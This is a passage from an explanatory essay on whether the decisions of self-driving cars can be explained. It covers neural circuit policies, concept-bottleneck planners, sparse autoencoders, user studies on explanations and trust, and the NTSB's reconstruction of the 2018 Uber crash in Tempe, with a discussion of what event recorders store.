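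However, the team calculated these maps from the activity of the convolutional layers alone. If someone replaced the 19 neurons with a random number generator, the map for a given image would stay the same. The map shows what the convolutional layers respond to, and the steering may depend on only part of that. People can also describe such maps in different ways. In the press release, Hasani said the NCP focuses on the kerb and the horizon, but the dissertation contrasts the NCP with networks that focus on the roadside.

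The evidence about single neurons comes from plots of their activity along the route. One interneuron was active in left turns and another in right turns. One command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns. Hasani labels another as handling small corrections on straight roads.

These labels are plausible, but an observer chose them by looking at activity on one track. The track runs through a forest, and if its left bends were shadier than the rest, a neuron that responded to shade would get the label "left turn". The team reduced this risk by drawing artificial shadows on the training images. A stronger test would be to hold the neuron at a constant value and check whether the car still turns left. In another chapter, Hasani ran a related test on LSTMs by removing units and measuring the effect on accuracy.

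Hasani also found that a single pattern of joint activity accounted for 92% of the variation in the NCP's neurons, compared with 51% for the LSTM. This makes the NCP easy to summarize, but it also means that its neurons mostly change together. Separate descriptions of the 19 neurons may therefore largely repeat the same information about how sharply the car is turning.

### Measuring whether neurons have separate roles

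In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2022), Wang, Xiao, Hasani and colleagues replaced labelling by eye with a repeatable procedure. They recorded a trained network in action and fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from facts about the world. In the driving task, these facts included the car's distance from the lane centre and the error in its heading. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "right of centre and pointing left", and the neuron should have a typical level of activity whenever that rule applies. For instance, one of the NCP's neurons made finer distinctions when the car was to the right of the lane centre.

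They applied this to three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-legged robot run, and controlling a car's steering and speed from camera images. They compared a feed-forward network with five recurrent designs of similar size. Two of these, ODE-RNN and CfC, are continuous-time networks, and CfC uses a direct formula instead of solving an equation step by step.

The table gives results for driving. For each rule, the information gap compares how much the best-matching and next-best neurons reveal about whether the rule applies. A large gap means that different neurons have different roles. Modularity measures whether each neuron is tied to only one rule. For the last column, Wang and colleagues inferred a rule from a neuron's activity and checked how many of the rule's conditions were true of the car at that moment.

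| Network | Information gap | Modularity | Rules per neuron | Conditions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.135 | 0.970 | 4.88 | 54% |
| GRU | 0.161 | 0.980 | 3.88 | 62% |
| LSTM | 0.195 | 0.985 | 4.25 | 52% |
| ODE-RNN | 0.159 | 0.977 | 5.25 | 55% |
| CfC | 0.139 | 0.968 | 5.50 | 55% |
| NCP | 0.390 | 0.977 | 4.12 | 60% |

The NCP's information gap is twice that of the next-best network, which is good evidence that its neurons overlap less. But the GRU needed fewer rules, and the LSTM was slightly more modular. Wang and colleagues report no spread for the driving results, so the small differences may be due to chance. The NCP had a clearer lead in the running task, where it needed 3.94 rules per neuron and the others needed between 5.62 and 6.00.

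The last column matters most to a crash investigator. For the NCP, about four in ten of the conditions inferred from a neuron's activity were false. An investigator with only the neuron recordings and these rules would often be wrong about where the car was in its lane.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that having few neurons does not by itself make a network interpretable, because one behaviour can be spread across several of them. They also note that people choose the facts in advance and that each rule covers a single moment. The trees, like a surrogate that receives only the current frame, therefore cannot link a neuron's activity to a pedestrian who has since disappeared.

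### Nine networks of the same size

If small size made a network readable, networks with equally few neurons should be about equally readable. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2026) allows a check of this, because it compares nine recurrent designs, each with 19 fully connected neurons behind a convolutional front end. The networks kept a simulated car in its lane in summer and winter scenes, and Farsang and Grosu measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the steering output. A score of 1 means a perfect correlation, positive or negative.

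| Network | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.395 | 0.368 |
| CT-RNN | 0.390 | 0.315 |
| LSTM | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Liquid time-constant | 0.666 | 0.662 |
| Newer liquid design | 0.645 | 0.766 |

The newer design has a second variable that controls how fast a neuron changes, and separate settings for each of a neuron's outgoing synapses. It did best in winter, but in summer the original liquid network scored slightly higher. The scores varied widely, so the ranking of these two is uncertain. The difference between the liquid networks and the others is larger and appears in both seasons. By this measure, the type of neuron matters a great deal even when the number of neurons is the same.

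The measure itself is questionable, however, because a network with 19 identical copies of the steering command would score a perfect 1, although nobody could learn from them why the car turned. The same network would score zero on Wang and colleagues' information gap. Farsang and Grosu concede that judging interpretability is "a tricky matter", and researchers have not settled whether a readable neuron should follow the steering or have a role of its own.

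### What remains unexplained

If the car swerved because a shadow resembled the edge of the road, an investigator could establish that one of the 32 features rose sharply, that it activated a particular interneuron, and that the signal passed through two command neurons to the motor neuron. But the mistake would have happened earlier, when the convolutional layers turned the shadow into that feature. Alexander Amini, another of the designers, said in the press release that the vision network decides which parts of the image are important. The team's saliency maps partly address this problem, but they don't show what each feature represents.

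The unnamed features also make it hard to prove anything useful about the 19 neurons. Nobody knows which combinations of the 32 features' values mean "pedestrian nearby", so using a solver on them runs into the same problem as using one on pixels.

The task is narrow as well. The NCP in the Prius did not control speed, so it could not have produced the phantom braking on the motorway, and the track test did not require it to deal with traffic. Lechner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by presenting NCPs as controllers for specific parts of a larger driving system. That use is reasonable, but the parts that detect other road users and decide when to brake would then need their own explanations.

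A network of 19 neurons is small enough to test thoroughly. An engineer can switch off one neuron at a time in 19 replays of the drive, and each pair in another 171. A 64-unit LSTM has 2,016 pairs, and a 512-unit network has 130,816. With the smaller network, the engineer could find out which neurons the swerve depended on without relying on anyone's labels for them. The engineer would still have to remove the shadow from the camera images and replay the drive to find out what in the scene activated those neurons.

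## Can human concepts be put on the decision path, and do they help people judge the car?

The 32 features that feed the neural circuit policy have no names, so an investigator who traces a swerve to one of them still can't say what it stood for. A concept bottleneck avoids this problem by design. Engineers choose a list of concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and train a network to estimate how strongly each one applies. The network must then compute its decision from those estimates alone:

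c = g(x), y = f(c)

Here x is the network's internal description of the scene, c is the list of concept estimates, and y is the decision.

Suppose a simple planner chooses between stopping, which always scores 0, and continuing, which scores 1 - 2v - 2b. Here v and b are estimates, from 0 to 1, of "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist", respectively.

| Situation | v | b | Score for continuing | Planner's choice |
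|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lane, phantom vehicle | 0.9 | 0 | -0.8 | Stop |
| Same scene, engineer sets v to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Continue |
| Real cyclist ahead, network misses it | 0 | 0 | 1 | Continue |

The second row is a counterfactual test, which confirms that v caused the stop in the first row. In the third row, b is zero, so anyone watching can tell that the planner is about to ignore a cyclist. Both situations came up when engineers put a concept layer in a real car.

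### Wrapping an existing planner

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, added such a layer to a planner from Motional, a driverless-taxi developer. The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. The planner scores a set of candidate paths. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) replaces the planner's last layer with a concept classifier, and only the classifier's outputs determine the scores. A display in the car shows the active concepts during the drive.

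The team trained the classifier on 130 million example scenes, each labelled with several concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They also trained CW-Net to mimic the original planner's decisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer who helped design CW-Net, reports that it drove within 1% as well as leading driving algorithms. He adds that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps. That made it a good subject for studying explanations, but its faults may not be typical of Motional's current cars.

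The planner encodes the scene with transformers and each candidate path with a recurrent network. As in ChauffeurNet, the recurrence runs along a path the car might take, so the hidden state summarises a possible future rather than carrying a memory of the road from one moment to the next. Results from CW-Net therefore apply to a planner that contains a recurrent network, but they don't show that named concepts can describe what a network remembers.

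### Three stops on a test track

Kenny and colleagues tried CW-Net on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. In one case the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there.

Removing the cone refuted the driver's theory, and that test didn't require a concept layer. The team got a better theory from the display, which an engineer can test by setting the concept to zero and replaying the approach. Without the display, the team would have had to guess what to remove next.

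In another case the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts indicated that it was not. MIT News reports that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. A separate emergency braking procedure stopped the car. Tomov writes that the vehicle as a whole did detect the cyclist but that the planner did not base its decision on that detection. After seeing the concepts displayed, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

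Someone watching only the car's behaviour would have counted each of those stops as a success. The stops are a real example of the problem with the car that stops for a child's shadow. The action was right, but the planner could not be relied on to repeat it without the backup.

In the remaining case, the car made unexpected stops near parked cars. Kenny and colleagues used a parallel variant of CW-Net here, in which the concept classifier ran beside the planner and did not influence the path. The classifier's output may have matched the planner's reasons, but the design did not guarantee it. This case is therefore weaker evidence for concepts on the decision path than the cone and cyclist cases.

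### How far the claim of causal faithfulness holds

The designers call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the concepts shown to the driver are the same ones that score the paths. This is an advantage over the sentence generators of Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, whose output had no effect on the steering. But the claim of causal faithfulness is narrower than it may appear.

It covers only the planner. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it", but when the car stopped for the cyclist, the emergency procedure did the braking. A crash investigator would need a record of both the concepts and which software was in control at each moment.

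The claim also applies to the wrapped planner, not the original. If CW-Net drives the car, this hardly matters, just as a decision tree that drives the car need not be a good copy of some network. If a company leaves the original planner in charge and runs CW-Net alongside it, CW-Net is a surrogate model. Two planners that drive almost equally well can still choose differently in a particular scene, so the 1% figure would not establish whether a concept explained a particular stop by the original planner.

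#### What the numbers carry besides their names

A concept's output is a graded number, so it can carry information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose "close to cyclist" is 0.81 near a cyclist on a dry road and 0.84 near one on a wet road. The driver sees the same label both times, but the layer that scores the paths can use the difference to make the car slow down on the wet road. Researchers call this leakage. Graded outputs leave plenty of room for it. Ten on/off concepts have 1,024 combinations, but ten graded concepts have about 10^20 if later layers can distinguish each output to two decimal places.

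Training may encourage this. A planner that accounts for wet roads is easier to copy if information about wetness gets through somehow, and a list of concepts that omits the weather has no proper place for that information.

An engineer can look for leakage by rounding every concept output to 0 or 1 and checking whether the planner still chooses the same paths. If the paths change, the planner was using the decimals, though perhaps for a legitimate reason, such as how close the cyclist was. A more specific test is to train a small model to predict whether the road is wet from the concept outputs alone, using scenes in which the cyclists are equally far away. If the model does much better than chance, the outputs carry information about wetness, and the engineer can then check whether the scoring layer uses it.

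#### Labels that are usually wrong

In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues report a precision of 23% for concept labels. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are correct, so 77% of the labels were false alarms.

Low precision is common when a concept is rare. Suppose a cyclist is close in 100 of 10,000 scenes, and a classifier detects 90 of them. If it also gives a false alarm in 3% of the other 9,900 scenes, it produces 297 false labels. Its precision is 90 out of 387, or 23%, even though it is right about 97% of all scenes. Such a classifier may be good, but a passenger who looks up whenever the label appears will usually see no cyclist close by.

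A wrong label can still be faithful, as "approaching stopped vehicle" was on the track, where it pointed to the planner's mistake.

Frequent false alarms also raise doubts about whether an output's name is accurate. If an output called "approaching stopped vehicle" is usually high when there is no stopped vehicle, it may respond to something broader, such as any place where cars tend to slow down. The company could then prove by replay that this output caused the braking and still be wrong to tell a court that the network had registered a stopped vehicle. To check the name, engineers should collect the false alarms and look for what they have in common.

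Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot explain why a concept fired. Tomov plausibly attributes the phantom vehicle to the planner's past training data, but CW-Net's display cannot confirm this. Explaining why the car braked still requires explaining why the concept's score was high, which depends on the unnamed layers before the classifier. This narrower question is easier to investigate, because an engineer can apply attribution to a single concept's output, then remove the highest-scoring parts of the scene and replay the approach.

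### Looking for concepts in a trained network

People must choose CW-Net's concepts in advance, so it cannot show a reason outside those concepts. A sparse autoencoder first finds recurring patterns in a trained network's activity, and people then try to name them.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied this method in July 2026 to two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPad. Both are transformer-based models that score candidate paths. Just before the scoring step, each path has a list of numbers x that describes it in relation to the scene. A single number in the list may respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder converts the list into a set of features z and then rebuilds it:

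z = E(x), x ≈ D z

E is a trained encoder, and each column of D is the pattern that one feature adds to the list. Training brings the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original while limiting how many features can be active at once. In the version Motzkus and Bernhard selected for GTRS, 64 of 256 features could be active for any path, and the rebuilt lists preserved 99.5% of the variation in the originals.

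To name a feature, they looked at the scenes that activated it most, grouped features that were often active together, and traced each feature's influence back to the camera image. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type or colour. They warn that not every feature matches a clear concept, and that the image maps can mislead when a feature stands for something like lighting, which has no single location.

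A feature can be active without favouring the path the model chose. In one scene, a feature linked to yellow markings at left turns was strongly active, but it counted against the chosen path, which was straight on. A dashboard that listed the most active features would have suggested a left turn.

The method also revealed unexpected faults. Removing the rear-facing camera from iPad's input left every feature unchanged, so the model apparently did not use information about what was behind the car. In GTRS, features for a car ahead influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. The association is understandable because cars often queue at lights, but a car ahead does not reliably indicate a red light.

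#### Suppressing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then set three of GTRS's features to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several of the model's scores, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. The table shows the results on recorded driving scenes. Higher numbers are better.

| Measure | Autoencoder only | Three features suppressed |
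|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited model also beat the original model, which had no autoencoder and scored 0.524 overall. It drove more cautiously, which improved its safety scores but reduced its progress.

This is good evidence that the three features together affect which path the model chooses, but the experiment doesn't separate their individual effects. The improvement in the overall score is harder to interpret because inserting an autoencoder disturbs the model even without suppressing any features. Across five versions of the same type of autoencoder, the overall score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552, and the highest also beat the original model's score. Suppressing several random sets of three features would show how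 much of the improvement came from choosing these three.

Motzkus and Bernhard identified feature 177 by its effect on the scores, and removing it helped, but they give it no human name. A regulator would learn only that something numbered 177 had made the model drive less safely. That is no more of a reason than "Unit 212 of the hidden state passed 0.5".

### Concepts in a memory

Neither team worked on a hidden state that carries information from frame to frame. To add a concept layer to such a network, engineers would need labels that describe the past as well as the present. For example, the toy controller brakes in four frames for each single-frame sighting of a pedestrian. If someone labeled the state of its memory in those frames "pedestrian visible", the label would match the current image in only one of the four, even though the memory was working as designed. The label "pedestrian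 recently visible" would fit better.

The position of the layer matters as well. Engineers could place it between the hidden state and the planned path:

h_t = f(h_(t-1), x_t), c_t = g(h_t), y_t = k(c_t)

Every decision then passes through named concepts, but the memory does not. At frame 4 of the toy example, the display would show "pedestrian recently visible", but an investigator would still have to replay the drive to find out which frame put that information into the memory.

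Alternatively, the concepts could be the only thing the network carries forward:

c_t = g(c_(t-1), x_t)

An investigator could then read the whole memory at every step, much as one can read ChauffeurNet's picture of the path so far. But the network would lose any information the designers had not named as a concept, unless it encoded that information in the decimals of the concept values. Such leakage would be a greater risk here than in CW-Net, because the concept values would be the only place to store information for later.

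A sparse autoencoder can be trained without labels, but naming its features would be harder. The frames that most strongly activate a feature for a remembered pedestrian may show an empty road, so people would have to watch the preceding seconds of video. The autoencoder would also have to cover all of the network's memory, because in an LSTM, removing a feature from the hidden state alone could leave a copy in the memory cell.

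Rebuilding the memory at every step creates another difficulty, because small errors feed into the next step. If each rebuild adds an error e to the toy controller's memory, the total stays below 5e, since old errors fade by a factor of 0.8. In a network that keeps its memory without fading, the total reaches 30e after three seconds at ten frames a second. Engineers can avoid most of this by leaving the memory as it is and subtracting only the contribution of the feature they want to test:

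h' = h - z_i d_i

where z_i is the feature's strength and d_i is its pattern.

Clearing the toy controller's memory once, at frame 3, stops the braking for good if the road is empty. If a pedestrian is still in view, the next frame refills the memory and the braking resumes. Clearing a feature once and then letting the network run could therefore help an engineer tell whether the car was braking for something in view or something in its memory.

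### Predicting the car and trusting it

A concept can be faithful and still not help people understand the car. Kenny and colleagues tested whether CW-Net's explanations improved understanding in a study with 120 participants, who rated their agreement with a mistaken account of the car's behaviour. Average agreement was 3.37 among those who saw the explanations and 5.46 among those who did not. The difference is large, although participants could reject the mistaken account without knowing the correct one.

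Later online studies, with more participants and real situations recorded in Las Vegas, directly tested how well people could predict what the car would do. MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved these predictions but does not give the size of the improvement.

How well people can predict the car's behavior is a better measure of an explanation than how much they trust the car. On the track, the safety driver trusted the planner less after the display showed that the planner was ignoring the cyclist. The explanation succeeded, but it would have counted as a failure in a study that measured only trust.

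Many studies concentrate on trust. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, a driving-simulator study of 32 people, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) found that explanations given before the car acted were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, but not with differences in anxiety or mental workload. In *What and When to Explain?*, an on-road study with mixed-reality displays, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) found that showing passengers what the car had detected improved trust, perceived safety and situational awareness, even without explaining causes.

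That last result is convenient for designers, since showing detected objects is easier than giving a faithful reason for the car's decision. But if people trust a car more after seeing what it detects, their trust is not evidence that they know why it acts. In the cyclist case, a display of detected objects could have included the cyclist and reinforced the driver's mistake.

### Explanations that are wrong or vague

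If labels are often false, it matters how people react to errors. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of simulated drives. Each participant saw three versions of the same drive that differed only in the car's explanation. A correct explanation might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". One faulty version gave a wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of the pedestrian, and the other also described an action the car was not taking. Ratings in the first two rows are out of 10.

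| Measure | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Preferred relying on the car to taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations lowered people's confidence even though the driving had not changed. Whether that reaction was reasonable depends on where the explanation comes from, which passengers have no way to tell. If it reports a concept on the decision path, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is a fault in the planner that could cause a crash the next time, so a passenger should lose some confidence. If a separate generator wrote the explanation, the error reveals little about the driving, and the loss of confidence is misplaced.

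The errors were easy to notice because each participant saw all three versions and the videos showed the pedestrian clearly. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system, and conflicting findings on whether explanations reduce or increase over-reliance. A passenger can see that "cyclist" is wrong when the road user is on foot, but when the explanation names the object correctly, looking out of the window won't show whether the planner was responding to something else.

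Vague statements can hide a car's perception errors. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride the car made only general statements of this kind, such as "stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane". On the other two it made specific statements, some of which contained errors, such as taking a pedestrian for a cyclist. There were errors in 1 of 22 statements on one of these rides and in 12 of 24 on the other. The car drove safely on all three rides. Participants rated their feelings on seven-point scales.

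| Explanations | Felt safety | Anxiety | Urge to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with 12 errors than on either of the other two. They felt about equally safe with vague explanations and with specific, nearly always correct ones. A company whose perception system makes frequent mistakes could therefore keep its passengers calm by giving them vague explanations.

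Omeiza and colleagues made the errors harmless so they could separate the effect of the explanations from that of bad driving. Hiding a mistake, such as taking a car for a van, may be kind to the passenger if it never changes what the vehicle does. But the passenger can't know that the errors are harmless, and the engineer and the regulator need to see them regardless. Giving passengers vague explanations is easier to defend if the company keeps the specific ones in a record that others can examine.

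### Passengers and safety drivers on real roads

People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so their reactions may not carry over to traffic. Xie, Wang and He (2025), in *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort*, tested a display in a commercial driverless taxi in Guangzhou. Sixteen people who had never ridden in an automated car each rode a 15-kilometre route twice. On one ride they could see the car's planned path on a screen, and on the other the researchers covered the screen.

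Seeing the path had no significant effect on trust or on how transparent the car seemed. With 16 passengers, the study could have detected only a fairly large effect. The passengers also had little reason to study the path, because they were watching documentaries and their pay depended partly on answering questions about them. Such distraction may be quite realistic, since many taxi passengers look at a screen rather than the road.

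The ride itself raised passengers' ratings of the car's transparency by 1.46 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not they had seen the path. Trust rose by 0.55 points after the first ride. To measure transparency, Xie and colleagues asked passengers whether they believed they could predict the car's behaviour, but did not test whether they actually could. Half an hour without incident made people feel that they understood the car. The safety driver on Motional's track came to trust the planner with cyclists in the same way.

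Such confidence is riskier for drivers who have to supervise a car. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Some knowingly bypassed the check that their hands were on the wheel, and others used the system in unsafe conditions because they did not understand its limits. The paper also describes a study by Chu and colleagues, in which 26 safety drivers coped with unpredictable vehicles by braking early, taking over before they had to and relying on informal advice from their colleagues.

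Theories such as "it stops for cones" could easily spread through that kind of advice. A concept display would let drivers check some of these theories, but it would also take their attention off the road. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang found in a simulator study with 39 people that drivers preferred more information, although it might slow their response to hazards. Asking safety drivers which display they like best is therefore a poor way to choose one.

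In a better trial, drivers would watch recordings that stop just before the car acts and predict what it will do next, and researchers would time their answers. The recordings would have to include the false alarms that a classifier with 23% precision produces, because a display that helps in three carefully examined cases may mislead drivers over an ordinary shift.

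## After a crash, can anyone reconstruct why the car acted?

A crash investigator has months to judge a car's reasons, rather than the second or two a safety driver has, and can use far more detail if somebody recorded it. The most detailed public reconstruction of an automated car's decisions concerns the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, took 20 months to complete it.

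### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and software. It was travelling at about 44 mph at night when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road where there was no crosswalk. The table, condensed from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

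| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
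| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of following that lane, while an object classed as "other" got no goal. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it treated the woman as a new object each time.

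The software had other faults besides the lost history. It classed her continuously as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. For the last second of that period, it was using her recent positions again, yet it predicted that she would follow the left lane. It never classed her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it could not have assigned her the goal of crossing mid-block, because it had no such goal for pedestrians, although Uber trained its human operators to watch for jaywalkers.

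At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

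The recorded speeds allow an estimate of how much the one-second delay mattered. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Uber capped the car's deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly braking could build up. Without the delay but with both limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Without the delay or the limit on build-up, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. Blaming only the delay would therefore be misleading.

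### Why outsiders could assess these reasons

Anyone can compare an entry such as "vehicle" with the video and see that it is wrong. Written rules then connect the wrong class to the wrong prediction, and the prediction to the late response. Unlike a sentence from a separate text generator, these intermediate results were part of how the software reached its decision. NTSB's description doesn't establish whether any part of the software was a recurrent network. But the memory that mattered was a list of past positions, and the software discarded it according to a rule that people could read.

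The NTSB could also judge Uber's reasons for the design. It accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable, but concluded that designing the car not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

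Without the car's internal record, people could easily reach the wrong conclusion. In *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, a talk given before the findings were known, Gilpin, then a doctoral student at MIT, complained that outside researchers had only a video and no internal data. She said the crash looked unavoidable so far, though her group had not fully tested this. The woman appears in the video only about two seconds before impact, but the car's radar had detected her 3.6 seconds before she became visible.

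The record doesn't show why the lidar data led the software to classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as something unknown. The NTSB says only that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. To find out why, an investigator would have to examine the classifier.

Investigators also depended on Uber for much of the evidence. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, they built the timeline from a data summary and a playback of sensor data, both supplied by Uber. They could check Uber's figures for the car's motion against Volvo's factory-fitted modules, but those modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the woman.

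Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The company reported that the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have prevented the crash. But among other changes, this version kept an object's history when its class changed, allowed for jaywalking and no longer delayed braking. The test therefore supports the changes as a whole but can't show which fault was decisive. To find that out, Uber would have had to rerun the March software with one change at a time.

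### The same crash with a hidden state

If an end-to-end recurrent controller had been driving instead, its log might contain the camera images, the steering and braking commands, and the hidden state at each moment. The log would not label any object as a bicycle, and no written rule would show when the network discarded earlier sightings.

Recording the hidden state would still be worthwhile, and it is cheap. For a hidden state of 256 numbers at two bytes each, stored ten times a second:

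256 × 2 × 10 × 3,600 = 18,432,000 bytes, or about 18 megabytes an hour

An LSTM also has a memory cell, and storing it doubles the record to 37 megabytes an hour. Without the memory cell, an hour of the record takes up about as much space as three uncompressed high-definition camera frames. A hidden state laid out as a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with 256 numbers in each, would fill 184 gigabytes an hour, so engineers might store it once every few seconds and recompute the states in between.

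The numbers become useful when engineers rerun the decision. They load the exact weights the car was using, restore a hidden state from before the incident and feed in the recorded inputs. If the network produces the same commands and hidden states as it did on the road, the replay is sound. They can then change one thing at a time. For a crash like the one in Tempe, three changes would be especially informative.

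| Change to the recording | What it would show if the braking stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Remove the woman throughout | The car's braking was not a response to her |
| Remove her until 1.5 seconds before impact | The earlier sightings did not affect the braking |
| Remove only the bicycle | The bicycle was not what delayed the braking |

The middle test checks whether the recurrent network has a fault like Uber's loss of tracking history. Investigators in Tempe could learn of that fault from a description of the software, but they would have to run experiments to find a similar one in a hidden state. The edits would also have to be consistent across every sensor the network uses, since the network has probably never received input in which a woman is missing from the camera images but present in the lidar data.

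A successful replay shows what this version of the network depended on in this situation, but not whether the action was right or why training produced that dependence. The replay is also exact only until the car does something different from what it did on the road. If the car brakes two seconds earlier in an edited replay, every later image in the recording shows the road from a place the car would not yet have reached. To find out whether earlier braking would have prevented the crash, engineers need a simulator and assumptions about how the other people would have moved.

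After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how its standard emergency braking, which was switched off while Uber's software drove, would have responded. It tried 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle, assuming a straight path, a constant pace and ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results suggest how Volvo's system might have performed but don't explain what Uber's software did.

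### What can spoil a replay

Missing sensor data is the most obvious problem. A crash can cut the power before the last frames are saved, and a company may keep only compressed video, which differs slightly from the images the network received. The log must also record which frames the network processed and when, because a recurrent network that skipped a frame on the road will have a different memory if it receives every frame in the laboratory.

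Software updates are easier to deal with, as long as the company keeps an exact copy of every version it puts on the road. Rerunning the crash with the newest version, as Uber did, shows only what that version would have done. If a world model draws random numbers while driving, the log must also include those numbers.

Even with the right software and inputs, a replay's arithmetic may differ from the car's. Computers round off as they add, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits of the total, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. Usually this makes no visible difference, but near a threshold it can reverse a decision. Suppose the toy controller from the first section has a memory of 0.4999, just below its braking threshold of 0.5. If that value is stored in the common two-byte format for fractions, it is rounded to exactly 0.5, and a replay that starts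 from it would brake, although the real car did not.

Starting the replay earlier helps because the toy controller's rounding error is multiplied by 0.8 at every step, so about a tenth remains after ten frames. In a network with longer memory, the error may persist or grow. Engineers should therefore repeat the unedited replay many times. If the car brakes in 60 out of 100 unedited runs, a single edited run in which it doesn't brake proves very little about the edit's effect.

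### What event recorders must store

An event recorder stores data from the seconds around a crash. The Volvo's factory modules covered 8 to 15 seconds, depending on the module. US rules don't require carmakers to fit a recorder, but Part 563 of the federal vehicle safety regulations specifies what any recorder they do fit must store, including speed, use of the brake and accelerator, seat belts and airbags. The original rule required two readings a second for the five seconds before the crash, too short a period to include the first detection in Tempe. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, extended the requirement to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, for future vehicles.

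UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply to automated lane keeping, requires an additional log of when the system is switched on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Neither set of rules requires the car to record object classes, planned paths or a network's internal states.

A recorder may also save nothing when a car hits a pedestrian. Under the US rule, the usual trigger is a change in speed of at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 0.15 seconds. Hitting a 30-kilogram child at 6 mph slows a two-tonne car by less than 0.1 mph. To investigate such a collision, investigators need the much larger logs that robotaxi companies keep for their own purposes.

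### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its peer-reviewed model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

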